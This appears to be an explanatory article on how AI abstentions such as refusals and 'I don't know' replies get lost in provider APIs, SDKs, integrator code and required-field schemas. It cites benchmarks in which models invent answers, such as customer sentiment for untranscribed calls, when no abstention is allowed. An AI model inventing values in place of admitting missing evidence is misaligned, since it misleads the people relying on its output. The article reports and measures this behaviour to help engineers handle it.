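# Typed Interfaces and Checked Errors for AI Abstentions: Can Calling Code Be Made to Handle Them?

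## What it means for a model to abstain and how the abstention gets lost

An abstention is an output in which an AI model withholds an answer. It may be a refusal on safety or policy grounds, a reply such as "I don't know," or a statement that the material provided lacks the evidence needed to answer. A person using a chatbot reads such a reply and understands it. But a great deal of software also calls models and acts on their output, often without anyone reading it. A program recognizes an abstention only if its author wrote code to recognize one. Otherwise the program can treat the abstention as an answer, and whatever depends on that answer goes wrong without an error message.

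Programmers face a similar problem when files go missing, networks fail or database records have empty fields. For decades, language designers have looked for ways to make programmers handle such cases, and some languages reject programs that don't. Model providers could build their interfaces on the same principle, and experience with those languages gives some idea of how well that would work.

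For example, a support desk takes 1,000 calls a day and creates a ticket for each one, with the customer's number, the date and a transcript. Every night a program sends the tickets one at a time to a model, which must return `customer_sentiment` as positive, neutral or negative. On 50 of the tickets the transcript is empty because nobody transcribed the call. Nothing else on those tickets indicates the customer's mood, so the accurate output is that there is no evidence.

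Suppose 190 of the 950 customers with transcripts were unhappy, which is 20%. If the other 50 tickets are all recorded as neutral, the chart a manager sees in the morning shows 190 out of 1,000, or 19%. Nobody will question a one-point drop. The distortion is worse where the missing transcripts cluster. If the transcription fault affects a single phone line that takes 60 calls a day, 50 of that line's 60 sentiment values aren't based on a transcript, and the manager may conclude that its customers are unusually calm.

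### One ticket, from the model to the database

For one of the 50, the program sends the model the ticket and an instruction to classify the customer's sentiment. A good output at this stage would be a sentence such as "There is no transcript, so I can't assess the sentiment." The model could also output "neutral", which seems reasonable when there is no text to read but is a guess.

The integrator (the person, team or AI agent that writes the code calling the model) may unintentionally push the model toward guessing. Programs handle free-form sentences poorly, so integrators often supply a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and values an output must contain. In a mode called structured output, the model's output has to fit that schema. If the support desk's schema permits only the words positive, neutral and negative, the model cannot use that field to abstain or report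 missing evidence. How models behave under such schemas is a question for experiment.

Suppose the schema leaves room for an abstention, or the desk uses no schema, and the model abstains. Its output returns through the provider's API (application programming interface), the fixed set of requests that the provider's servers accept and responses that they send back. A response contains the model's output, facts about it such as its length and why the model stopped writing, and a status code that indicates to the calling program whether the exchange worked. An abstention usually comes with the code for success, which is reasonable because the server received a valid request, ran the model and delivered the output. The details differ by provider, but whatever marks the response as an abstention is generally next to the output or in its wording, and a program can read the output without checking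 for the mark.

Most integrators use the provider's SDK (software development kit), a library that lets programs in a given language call the model, rather than work with raw API responses. The integrator's code calls an SDK function, whose return value is the model's output. Every value has a type, such as whole number, date or text, which determines what a program may do with it. A language can use types to stop a program from dividing a date by a name. But if the SDK returns the output as plain text, "negative" and "There is no transcript" have the same type, so their type doesn't distinguish them.

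An SDK can also raise an exception, a signal that interrupts the program and passes up through the code until some part catches it. If no part does, the program stops. Exceptions are therefore hard to miss, but an integrator can silence them very easily.

The ticket then reaches the integrator's own code, where a line or two is enough to lose the abstention. The code may search the text for the word "negative", then for "positive", and treat anything else as neutral. The sentence about the missing transcript then comes out neutral, while a more careful abstention, such as "I can't tell whether the customer was positive or negative", comes out negative. Or the code may look for the `customer_sentiment` field and default to neutral if the field is missing. If the SDK raised an exception, the integrator may have told the program to catch any exception and carry on, so that one bad ticket does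 not halt the nightly run. In a loop over 1,000 tickets, the sentiment variable can then still contain the previous ticket's value, which the program saves for the current ticket.

The last place an abstention can be lost is the database. Most databases have a marker, null, for an absent value, and a careful integrator would store a null here, ideally with a reason beside it. But the designer of the table may have forbidden nulls in that column and set neutral as the default. Even a stored null can be lost later. Databases normally skip nulls when they compute an average, so the morning chart may show the average of 950 tickets under a heading of 1,000. Some reporting code turns blanks into zeros, and on a scale from −1 for negative to +1 for positive, zero means neutral. Once the word or the number is in the table, the 50 abstentions look the same as customers who really were neutral. To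 find them, someone would have to go back to the tickets or to a log of the model's original output.

A language can rule out some of these losses before the program runs. In languages such as Java and Rust, a compiler translates the integrator's code into a form that a machine can run, and checks it along the way. If a value's type allows the value to be absent, and the code treats it as ordinary text anyway, the compiler can reject the program. This compile-time check covers every path through the code, including paths that no test has exercised, whereas a run-time check fires only when a ticket with no transcript arrives. Python, a very common choice for code that calls models, has no compile-time check of this kind by default, so teams that want one run a separate type checker.

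### Four outcomes that call for different code

The missing transcript is only one thing that can go wrong with a ticket. Besides a plain answer, calling code can receive at least four outcomes that need different remedies: a refusal, a statement that the model doesn't know, a low-confidence answer, and a truncated answer.

A refusal is an abstention on safety or policy grounds. Suppose a caller threatened a member of staff, and the model declines to process the transcript. The transcript contains all the evidence needed to classify the ticket, and the sentiment is fairly clear. A person could classify it, and a fallback model, which receives requests that the first model has refused, might also be able to. Retrying the same request with the same model is less likely to work.

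Neither a person nor a second model can classify the untranscribed call until someone finds the recording. Retrying here does harm, because a program that keeps asking until it gets one of the three permitted words will probably get one eventually, and it will be a guess. A model may also abstain because the answer exists but the model has not learned it, and then a search tool might help. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of factual questions, gives the same "not attempted" grade to outputs that state a lack of knowledge and outputs that indicate a need for more context. Its sample abstention, on the heating value of coal coke, begins "I'm not certain of the exact value". One grade is enough for scoring a model, but an integrator needs to know which case occurred to decide whether to run a search or find a missing file.

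An answer with low confidence is not an abstention, because the program still gets a usable value, along with a warning. Suppose a customer says "Oh, wonderful, another form", and the model returns negative with an estimated 55% chance that the label is right. Somebody has to decide how much doubt is too much. That depends partly on the use. An estimate of 55% may be enough for a monthly chart but not for deciding which customers get a refund. It also depends on whether the estimates are accurate, that is, whether labels with an estimate of 55% are right about 55% of the time.

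Truncation occurs when a model's output reaches a length cap set by the provider or integrator, regardless of what the model knows or what policy allows. When the output has to fit a schema, truncation often leaves a fragment that the program cannot read, and the program raises an error. Truncated free text is riskier because it can look complete. If the desk asks for a short summary as well as a label, "The customer was pleased with the refund" may be the first half of a sentence that would have gone on to describe a second wrong charge. The usual fix is to ask again with a higher cap, which would not help with the missing transcript.

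An interface that reports all four as a generic error leaves the integrator to work out the remedy alone.

### Handled, suppressed or unnoticed

Even when the report of an abstention is clear, the integrator's code still has to handle it, which means taking a step that suits the outcome. For the untranscribed ticket, the program might store "no evidence", queue the call for transcription, and leave the ticket out of the chart with a note that 50 tickets are missing.

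The integrator may instead acknowledge the abstention and suppress it, with a rule such as "if there is no evidence, save neutral". If the abstention arrives as an exception, the code catches it and continues as if nothing had happened, which programmers call swallowing the exception. Suppression can be defensible, for example when the desk uses sentiment only to decide whom to call back first and puts the unknown customers in the middle of the queue.

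Alternatively, nobody noticed that there was anything to decide. The integrator tried the program on ten tickets, all of which had transcripts, and wrote no code to handle abstentions.

The manager cannot tell a suppressed abstention from an unnoticed one, because both appear on the chart as neutral. A compiler can, because it can detect a missing branch in the code. However, it cannot check whether an existing branch is sensible, and it would accept "if there is no evidence, save neutral". A compile-time check can therefore force an integrator who would have overlooked the abstention to write something, but that may be either proper handling or the shortest line that clears the error. Much of the case for typed abstentions depends on how often programmers do each, which is an empirical question. Suppression is at least easier to review than omission, because a reviewer can search for the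 offending line and ask why it is there.

### Abstentions that the model never makes

An interface can carry only the abstentions that a model makes, and models often guess instead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Models get no documents or search tools and are told to answer only if confident. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model answered wrongly, answered partially or did not attempt. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate in late October at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the two lowest of any model, and at 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence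 Index* (2026) gave higher November rates for OpenAI's newer models, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra is also second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it gets right, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still be poor at abstaining. Older figures, such as the 81% that Jackson and colleagues reported for GPT-5 in 2025, are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones.

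These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so its 11% applies to the remaining 42% and comes to between four and five wrong answers per hundred questions. The figures also don't carry over directly to the support desk. AA-Omniscience tests whether a model can recall a fact, while a missing transcript is a gap in the input, which may be easier to spot. But the benchmark's instructions encourage abstention, and an integrator's prompt may well not. To illustrate the range, a rate of 4% would mean 2 invented sentiments a day from the 50 empty tickets, and a rate of 59% would mean about 30. All of these would be valid values of the right type, so no compiler could detect them. The desk could prevent them with a line of code that skips any ticket whose transcript is empty, but that check would miss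 gaps the integrator did not foresee, such as a transcript of eleven minutes of hold music.

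## How model APIs report abstentions and how applications read them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all mark at least some refusals in their API responses in a way that a program can check. Their response formats have no equivalent mark for "I don't know."

### What a program receives after a refusal

Programs call Anthropic's Claude models through the Messages API, and every successful response contains a `stop_reason` field. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven possible values. The most common, `end_turn`, means Claude finished normally, while `max_tokens` means the output reached the length cap and `refusal` means Claude declined to respond. A refusal has the HTTP status code 200, the standard code for success, and comes with a `stop_details` object. In an example in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, this object contains the policy category "cyber" and a one-sentence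 explanation. A program that reads these fields can tell a refusal from a truncated output and choose a remedy.

Because a refusal comes back with a success code, a monitoring system that counts failed requests will miss it, as Anthropic warns. The same problem affects batch processing, in which an integrator submits many requests together and collects the results later. The support desk might well use it for its nightly run, and a refused ticket would come back labeled "succeeded". In Managed Agents, a service that Anthropic offers in beta, a refused turn can have the stop reason `end_turn`. Integrators there also have to check `stop_details`, but that object can be null on a refused turn, so neither field is enough alone.

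OpenAI returns a refusal in its own field, because a refusal generally doesn't fit the schema the integrator supplied. It launched this field on August 6, 2024, together with its structured output mode. In the example in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the `refusal` field contains a short apology and the usual `content` field is missing. The `finish_reason` field, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's `stop_reason`, is "stop", as it is after an ordinary answer, so an integrator who is used to Anthropic's format and checks only that field will miss the refusal. The announcement also describes the `refusal` field inconsistently, as a string in one place and as a true-or-false value in another. Code that tests whether the field equals `true` would not detect the apology in the example.

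OpenAI's newer Responses API returns its output as a list of items, and a refusal is an item of type "refusal" inside a message. Code written for the older format therefore needs a new way to find the answer and a new check for refusals.

Google's current interface for its Gemini models, the Interactions API, treats a block as an error. According to Google's *Safety settings*, if a safety filter blocks the input or the model's output, the request fails with status code 400, which normally indicates a faulty request. The error includes a code for the reason, such as `safety` or `prohibited_content`, and Google withholds the blocked content. A program that runs an interaction in the background gets no such error response, so it has to check whether the interaction's status is "failed" and then look through a list of errors.

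Google's older method, `generateContent`, instead returns an incomplete response. If a filter blocks the prompt, the response has no `candidates`, the list that normally holds the outputs, and Google Cloud puts the reason in a separate field. If a filter blocks the output, the list does contain a candidate, but the filter clears its content, as Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains. Code that assumes the response contains text can fail in either case. In *response.text quick accessor bug*, a user of Google's older Python SDK reported that reading the text sometimes raised an exception, even with the safety settings turned off. stijnstroobants reported a similar crash in the Gemini module for Drupal, a website management system, and proposed checking for an empty list. Such a check is sensible, but if the code merely skips the empty list, the failure goes unreported.

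The table shows the shortest code a hurried integrator might write for the current interfaces. It also shows what happens when a safety filter or the model refuses the threatening caller's ticket, and when the model abstains on a ticket with no transcript.

| Interface | Shortest code | Refusal | No transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Messages, Python | `response.content[0].text` | A crash if there is no text yet, otherwise a fragment | A sentence that looks like an answer |
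| OpenAI Chat Completions with a schema, Python | `completion.choices[0].message.parsed` | Null, then a crash when the code reads a field from it | A value that fits the schema |
| OpenAI Chat Completions with a schema, Go | `completion.Choices[0].Message.Content` | An empty string | Text that fits the schema |
| Google Interactions, Python | `interaction.output_text` | An exception before this line runs | A sentence that looks like an answer |

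With Anthropic's API, the result depends on timing. Its classifiers, separate systems that screen for policy violations, can interrupt Claude partway through an output, and the response then contains whatever Claude had already written. In Anthropic's example this is "Hello..", but a fragment of a ticket summary could be mistaken for a complete summary. If the interruption comes before any text, the list of content blocks can be empty, and code that reads its first element will crash. Anthropic's samples avoid the crash by searching for a text block and using an empty string if there is none, but the support desk's word search would then record the threatening caller as neutral.

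With OpenAI, the result depends on the programming language. In Python, the program gets the null value `None` and crashes as soon as it tries to read `customer_sentiment` from it. In Go, a string always has a value, so a missing field becomes an empty string and the program continues until a later step tries to interpret the blank. Faithfully translating a program from Python to Go could therefore turn a crash into a blank entry.

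Google's exception is the hardest to miss, although a catch-all handler would treat it in the same way as a lost connection.

### Refusals have a field, but "I don't know" is ordinary text

None of Anthropic's seven stop reasons means that the model lacks evidence or knowledge. OpenAI's guide to structured output reserves the refusal field for safety refusals, and Google's codes for blocked requests all concern safety or prohibited material. If Claude reports that a ticket has no transcript, for example, the response has status code 200 and the stop reason `end_turn`, so the abstention appears only in the text.

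As a workaround for inputs that don't suit the task, OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a particular sentence. This gives the integrator something definite to check. But because the integrator invented the signal, no SDK or framework will recognize it, and a colleague who later edits the prompt can break the check without causing a compile error.

Some refusals lack a marker too. Anthropic's API gives refusals by its classifiers the stop reason `refusal` and input validation errors the status code 400, but refusals that Claude writes itself arrive as standard text. Anthropic's documentation is not entirely consistent, because the quick reference in *Stop reasons and fallback* describes `refusal` as "Claude declined to respond", which seems to cover any refusal, while the fuller description attributes the value to safety classifiers. The wording about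 standard text is more explicit, so for now `refusal` is a reliable sign of a refusal, but Claude may also refuse without it. This could change, because Anthropic tells integrators that it is consolidating refusal handling around that stop reason.

OpenAI's field instead marks refusals that the model itself generates in place of output that fits the schema, which are close to the kind that Anthropic sends as plain text. Google turns off its adjustable safety filters by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because it considers them safe enough for most uses without the filters, though some protections, such as those for child safety, always stay on. Most Gemini refusals therefore probably reach integrators as ordinary text.

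An empty output doesn't reliably indicate a refusal either. Anthropic notes that Claude sometimes returns no content with the stop reason `end_turn`, typically after a tool call, because it has treated its turn as complete. In *Gemini 3.0/2.5 API returns HTTP 200 with empty content*, a user described responses with a success code and a normal finish reason but no text, although the model had produced about 1,500 tokens of reasoning. Another user, in *Gemini API Empty Response Bug Report*, was extracting data from 50 scanned German company directories from the 1930s. For five files, the API returned nothing on every attempt and reported no error, yet Google's web interface extracted their data. Neither user had found the cause. If the second user's program had recorded "no evidence" for every blank, it would have mislabeled five readable documents.

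### What the providers' sample code does

Developers often start from the provider's sample code, so its patterns tend to spread. Anthropic advises developers to check `stop_reason` in every response and supplies a function that does so. The function has separate branches for refusals, truncation, tool calls and paused turns. A final catch-all branch returns the first piece of text, or an empty string if there is none.

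This works with today's seven values, because only `end_turn` and `stop_sequence` reach the last branch, and both accompany ordinary answers. It can fail when Anthropic adds a value. Streaming responses began to return `refusal` with the Claude 4 models, and `model_context_window_exceeded`, which means that the model reached its context limit, became standard with Claude 4.5. If an integrator had written such a function for an older model and then switched to a newer one, the function would have treated both outcomes as answers. Naming the two ordinary values and raising an error for anything else would prevent this, but a harmless new value would then stop the program.

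Some other samples in the same guide do not check for refusals. One reports how many tokens Claude generated and labels every outcome except the two kinds of truncation "natural completion", so it would label a refusal that way too. Another assembles a long output from up to three requests. It asks Claude to continue only after `max_tokens`, and otherwise returns the text collected so far. If a classifier refuses on the second request, the function returns the first part of the output, possibly with a fragment of the second. The return value is a plain string, so the calling code cannot detect the refusal. The function can also return truncated output after its third request without indicating that it is incomplete.

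OpenAI's guide opens with samples that read the parsed object without checking for a refusal, and introduces the check further down. Its most instructive sample is for JSON mode, an older feature that ensures the output is JSON but doesn't enforce a schema. The Python version sensibly raises an error if the output is truncated, so that the program doesn't use half an answer. But the whole sample is inside a `try` block, and the handler catches every exception, prints it, and lets the program continue.

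The same sample keeps running after it prints a refusal. A refusal can have the finish reason "stop", as in OpenAI's 2024 example, so the code then enters the branch for normal answers and prints the `content` field too. According to a comment in the sample, this field contains the explanation for the refusal, but the 2024 example has no such field. Depending on which is right, the Python code prints either the explanation or `None` where the answer belongs. The Go version returns after printing the refusal, so it never reaches that branch.

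These are teaching samples, with comments instructing readers to add their own error handling. But an integrator who replaces `print` with a database write will keep the rest of the sample's structure, including the missing `return`. The guide also has a stricter sample in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, which throws an error if there is no content. It would stop on a refusal like the one in the 2024 example, but the error message would mention only missing output.

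Google's samples vary by language as well. In *Safety settings*, the Java sample converts missing text to an empty string and the Go sample prints nothing. Blocks now produce an error, so neither sample hides them, but both would hide unexplained empty responses like those that users have reported. By contrast, a Java sample for the older method, in Google Cloud's *Generate text with safety settings*, throws an exception if there is no candidate and otherwise prints the finish reason, which is `SAFETY` for a blocked output.

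### How libraries and frameworks lose the signal

Many programs call a model through third-party code rather than the provider's SDK, and that code has to pass the marker on. The go-openai library, which lets Go programs call OpenAI's models, initially had no refusal field. On September 4, four weeks after OpenAI launched the field, qhenkart (2024) submitted *Add refusal*, which added it to the library. The library's owner merged the fix on September 11.

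The delay matters because Go's standard decoder discards any field that the library's response type doesn't list. During those five weeks, the library could drop a refusal from OpenAI and leave the calling program with only an empty string. An integrator who worked with the raw response would still have had the refusal in the data.

Some layers translate the signal. LangChain, a framework that offers a common interface to models from many providers, converts an OpenAI refusal into an exception named `OpenAIRefusalError`. Supermodel's *test_openai_structured_output_refusal_handling_responses_api()* reproduces one of LangChain's tests for this conversion. The test fails if the code raises a `ValueError`, a generic Python exception with many other possible causes. The distinction is useful because an integrator might want to send a refusal to a person and a formatting error back to the model.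 However, the test passes if the code raises no exception, so it would not detect a version of LangChain that silently dropped the refusal, though another test might.

The code editor Zed had a gap of this kind with Gemini. Before a September 2025 change titled *language_models*, users got no feedback when Google blocked their prompts. The developers added 18 lines that treat a block as a refusal and show an error message. The new code groups several of Google's reasons together, including `OTHER`, so users can now see that something went wrong but may not learn exactly what.

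Compatibility layers can give integrators a reason to remove the marker. Google offers an endpoint that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so that a program written for OpenAI can call Gemini. In *OpenAI Compatibility API does not support message.refusal field set to null*, an integrator reported that OpenAI's Java SDK includes an empty refusal field when it sends back earlier messages, and that Google's endpoint rejected these requests even though they contained no refusal. The integrator wrote code to drop the field when it was empty, which is harmless, and asked Google to fix the endpoint. Another integrator might drop the field every time, which would also remove real refusals.

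### What studies of applications have found

The studies described here measured mistakes in how real applications use AI services, mostly in older code. The most relevant mistake is reading the main output while ignoring a field that qualifies it. None of these studies counted how many applications check for a refusal.

Wan, Liu and colleagues, in *Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?* (2021), examined 360 open-source applications that used AI services from Google or Amazon, in the versions available on August 1, 2020. These services predate today's general-purpose chat models and perform narrower tasks, such as transcribing speech or detecting objects in a photo. The researchers checked about 1,200 randomly selected applications to find 360 that were more than toy projects, then inspected each use of a service by hand. They found misuse in 69% of the applications. Much of it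 only made programs slower or more expensive, for example by sending needlessly large images, so the 69% figure is weak evidence of how applications handle abstentions.

The result on sentiment is closer to the support desk's problem. Google's service returned a score from −1 to 1 for how negative or positive a text was, and a magnitude, from zero upward, for how strong the emotion was. Google told developers in its documentation to use both, and to treat the text as neutral if either was close to zero. Of the 62 applications that used the service, 24 (39%) misinterpreted its output. JournalBot, a journal application, checked only whether the score was below zero, so it could suggest to a user who had written a nearly emotionless entry that they were going through a bad time. JournalBot's developers confirmed the bug when Wan and colleagues reported it. A low magnitude has a similar role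 to an abstention, though it isn't one, because it means the program shouldn't make much of the score.

In the same study, 206 of the 360 applications neither checked that their inputs were acceptable nor handled the exceptions that the services raised for unacceptable ones. Those programs could crash on an oversized image, which is bad for the user but hard to overlook. JournalBot's mistake was easier to miss because it produced a plausible message every time.

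To see whether the sentiment problem was widespread, Wan and colleagues also wrote a program that searched for code using the score without the magnitude. It flagged 360 of 975 applications (37%), and only one of the 30 the researchers inspected was a false alarm. However, when Ben Amor, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) ran the same program on 68 other repositories in *MLmisFinder*, only 17.3% of its reports were correct. The samples differ, since all 975 applications in the original search used Google's sentiment service, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the 37%. The 39% is more reliable because it comes from manual inspection, although the sample was only 62 applications.

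The newer tool, MLmisFinder, found misinterpreted output in 1.5% of 817 repositories, or about 12. Many of those repositories train their own models or use services without a second field to ignore, whereas the 39% covers only applications that used the sentiment service, so the lower rate doesn't show that developers had nearly solved the problem. MLmisFinder also found only 76% of the misinterpreted outputs in 107 repositories that the researchers checked by hand.

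Practitioners report the problem more often. Ben Amor, Abdellatif and Ghaleb (2025), in *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses*, surveyed 50 people who work with these services, and 80% agreed that misinterpreting output is a misuse. Of those who agreed, 20% said they encountered it in most projects and 62% in some. These percentages are rough, because respondents answered from memory and only 12% of the people invited took part. Respondents blamed misuses in general on a poor understanding of what the services can do (58%) and a lack of documentation (50%). If they are right, many integrators overlook the second field because they don't know what it is for, and a compiler error that named it could help them.

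The main evidence on applications built on large language models comes from *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which studied 100 open-source applications that look up relevant documents and give them to a model along with the user's question. The code dates from May 22, 2024, about eleven weeks before OpenAI launched its refusal field. The researchers read more than 3,000 issue reports, reproduced many of the faults and identified 546 defects.

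Shao and colleagues found "sketchy error handling" in 10 of the 100 applications. They counted applications in which they managed to trigger a failure that stopped the program. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often developers swallow errors, because an application that hid its errors and continued would not necessarily be counted. One of the 10 was DB-GPT, which translates a user's request into a database query. When the query had a syntax error, DB-GPT displayed a generic application error with no details and did not try to repair the query. In a test with 1,534 requests, 24% of the queries had syntax errors. Simple rules or sending the error message back to the model could have fixed about a quarter of those.

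Missing evidence was a more common weakness. In 83 of the applications, the code did not check whether the model could read the input. PDF-ChatBot, which answers questions about documents, accepted scanned pages that its model could not read and treated them as an empty file. This is nearly the same problem as the support desk's missing transcripts, and it has a similar remedy. The program could check for text before calling the model and convert the scan to text if there is none.

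Shao and colleagues also give an example of how hard it can be to recognize an abstention from its wording. The application privateGPT sometimes returned "I don't know" followed by stray symbols and people's names. A program that compared the whole output with "I don't know" would have missed this abstention, and one that searched for the phrase anywhere could wrongly classify a genuine answer as an abstention because it quoted the phrase.

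In 26 applications, the model's output did not fit the format the rest of the program needed. The finance module of h2oGPT, a document-processing application, required JSON, but its model sometimes produced a different notation that the program failed to decode. Even when decoding worked, the output could lack a required field or contain a date in the wrong format. Structured output is designed to prevent such failures and has probably made many of them rarer since 2024. A decoding failure at least alerted the program, which a guess that fits the schema does not do.

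## Whether the output schema leaves the model room to abstain

An integrator can handle an abstention only if the output schema lets the model express one. It is easy to leave that option out by accident when using structured output, which providers recommend as the reliable way to get usable data from a model.

### How structured output restricts a model

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one. If the integrator only describes the schema in the prompt, the model can still write something else, such as an explanation of why it can't fill in the fields.

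Structured output modes prevent this through constrained decoding. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) explains that the provider compiles the schema into a grammar, which determines the tokens that may come next at each point in the output. The software picks only from those tokens. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer such a mode, and Anthropic promises integrators that the output of its version, *structured outputs*, will always be valid.

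Suppose the model has just written the field name `customer_sentiment` for a ticket with no transcript. For simplicity, treat each sentiment as a single token. The model might give 90% of the probability to tokens that would begin an abstention, 6% to "neutral", 3% to "negative" and 1% to "positive". The grammar removes the 90%, and the software rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

p′(t) = p(t) / P, where P is the total probability of the permitted tokens.

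Here P is 10%, so "neutral" rises from 6% to 60%, "negative" to 30% and "positive" to 10%. The program most likely receives "neutral", and the value doesn't show that the model originally gave it a probability of only 6%.

The trouble comes from requiring a field that accepts only a closed list of values (an enum). A required text field is less restrictive, because the model can write "no quote available" in it. OpenAI warns that the model will always try to follow the schema, which can produce hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema. The separate refusal field doesn't help here, because it covers only safety refusals.

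### PhantomFill: one question in three formats

*PhantomFill* (Usman, July 2026) measured how much the format matters by testing thirteen models on questions that had no answer. The main inputs were 40 social media posts on subjects such as health claims, urban policy and personal finance. Each post came with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people had reacted.

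Usman kept the post and the question the same and varied only the format:

- In the prose format, the model wrote two to four sentences.
- In the second format, the model filled in a JSON schema in which every field accepted an abstention value, either `insufficient_evidence` or null.
- In the third, the schema had only required fields: a closed list for sentiment, a list of themes with a minimum length, and a representative reaction.

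Any concrete statement about the reaction counted as a fabrication. A script scored the JSON outputs. Another model judged the prose, and a second judge agreed with it 93% of the time. The table shows the share of trials in which each model fabricated, with models ordered from the lowest rate in prose to the highest. Each cell covers 40 trials, except for Opus 4.8, which had 53 in each JSON format.

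| Model | Prose | Abstention value offered | Required fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
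| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 2B (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 fabricated once in 40 trials when it answered in prose, never when the schema offered an abstention value, and every time when the schema offered none. With so few trials, the difference between one fabrication and none isn't meaningful. The jump to 100% is far too large to be chance, and only the format had changed.

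The schema explains less of the fabrication by the nine open-weight models, which rarely abstain in any format. Eight of them fabricated in at least 82% of trials even in prose, so required fields could not raise their rates much. When the schema offered an abstention value, all nine still fabricated in 60% to 100% of trials. Only Gemma 4 26B clearly fabricated less with that option than in prose, and the smaller Gemma 4 e4B fabricated more.

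In these tests the schema was only part of the prompt, so a model could still break it. Usman therefore repeated the test on five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding. They fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials when the schema had no abstention value, and in 100% when it had one. In 203 trials, no model used the abstention value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. Two models used it a total of 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy, after giving full answers in the other fields. Usman concludes that the models noticed the option and avoided it where using it would have meant withholding an answer. That may be right, but the other three models never used it, and the wording of the controversy field could also explain the 12 cases.

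Telling a model not to guess did not reliably help either. Usman added an instruction that forbade inferring sentiment and required the model to say when there was no reaction data. The instruction had cut fabrication from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the prose task, but with required fields it changed nothing for four of the six models he tried, including GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 rarely fabricated with or without it. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null in every field, but the required fields did not allow null, so constrained decoding would presumably have blocked that too. This part of the study had only 10 trials per model, but a team that has tested such an instruction in prose should still test it again after adding a schema.

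### An untranscribed call, and models that break the format

Usman's second set of inputs closely resembles the support desk's problem. He wrote 20 tickets that gave details such as the call's length, its priority and the number of earlier contacts, but replaced the message with a note saying that the audio had not been transcribed. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0% of trials when answering in prose, 0% with an abstention value and 100% with required fields.

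Most of the fabrications were in `customer_sentiment`, a closed list for which GPT-5.5 invented a value on all 20 tickets. For instance, it inferred from a high priority and three earlier contacts that the customer was "frustrated". It also invented complaints on 3 tickets, in a field that required a minimum number of items. It never invented a quotation, because it could write in the text field that none was available. This result contradicts the claim in Usman's abstract that GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard." A team could find the riskiest fields in its own schemas with a script that flags every required closed list without an abstention value.

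None of the three Claude models fabricated anything about these tickets in any format. When the fields were required, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time. Opus returned valid JSON in its own schema, with a status of `insufficient_data` and a reason. When Usman supplied the transcripts, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals weren't due to general caution.

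The same models behaved differently on the social media posts. Sonnet fabricated in 90% of those trials with either schema. Haiku refused in all 40 trials when the fields were required, but fabricated in 58% when the schema offered an abstention value, so adding one would have made its outputs less honest. Opus mostly refused. Model size doesn't explain this pattern, and Usman attributes it to training. A good result on one kind of document is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle another.

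A refusal in the wrong format is honest, but the desk's program would fail to read `customer_sentiment` and might stop the nightly run. Usman calls this problem the "refusal tax." On the posts, only GPT-5.5 with an abstention value in the schema avoided both fabrication and broken formats. Constrained decoding avoids the tax by making such refusals impossible, but Usman did not test what the Claude models do when they can't break the format.

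One researcher ran these tests on synthetic English inputs and accessed the commercial models through command-line tools that may add their own instructions. Several of the models are also out of date. In its structured output guide, OpenAI now recommends GPT-5.6 for new projects, and Anthropic uses Claude Opus 5.5 in its sample code. The percentages therefore shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models. The mechanism still applies, though, because newer models also can't output a value that the grammar forbids.

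### Whether models use an abstention value

No one seems to have directly replicated PhantomFill on the newer commercial models. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) is the closest follow-up, and it used real documents and a preregistered analysis plan. It tested eight open-weight models on extracting lists, such as the requests in an email, under a schema that required a minimum number of entries. In one example, the email contained one request and the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, another sentence from the email, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

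When constrained decoding enforced a minimum number of entries that the document couldn't meet, 90.1% of the lists contained too many. Letting the models write "N/A" lowered this to 51.0%. The option worked better on 105 documents that contained nothing to extract. With an enforced minimum of one entry, the models supplied at least one on 82.4% of attempts. This fell to 30.0% when they could write "N/A", slightly below the 34.9% with no minimum.

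So an abstention value can help open-weight models a lot, which PhantomFill alone would not suggest. Barali and Paudel also told the models in the prompt when to use "N/A", and some of their models were larger than any of Usman's open-weight ones. Their two smallest models, Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, still padded 90% and 83% of their lists, which agrees with Usman's results for the same two models.

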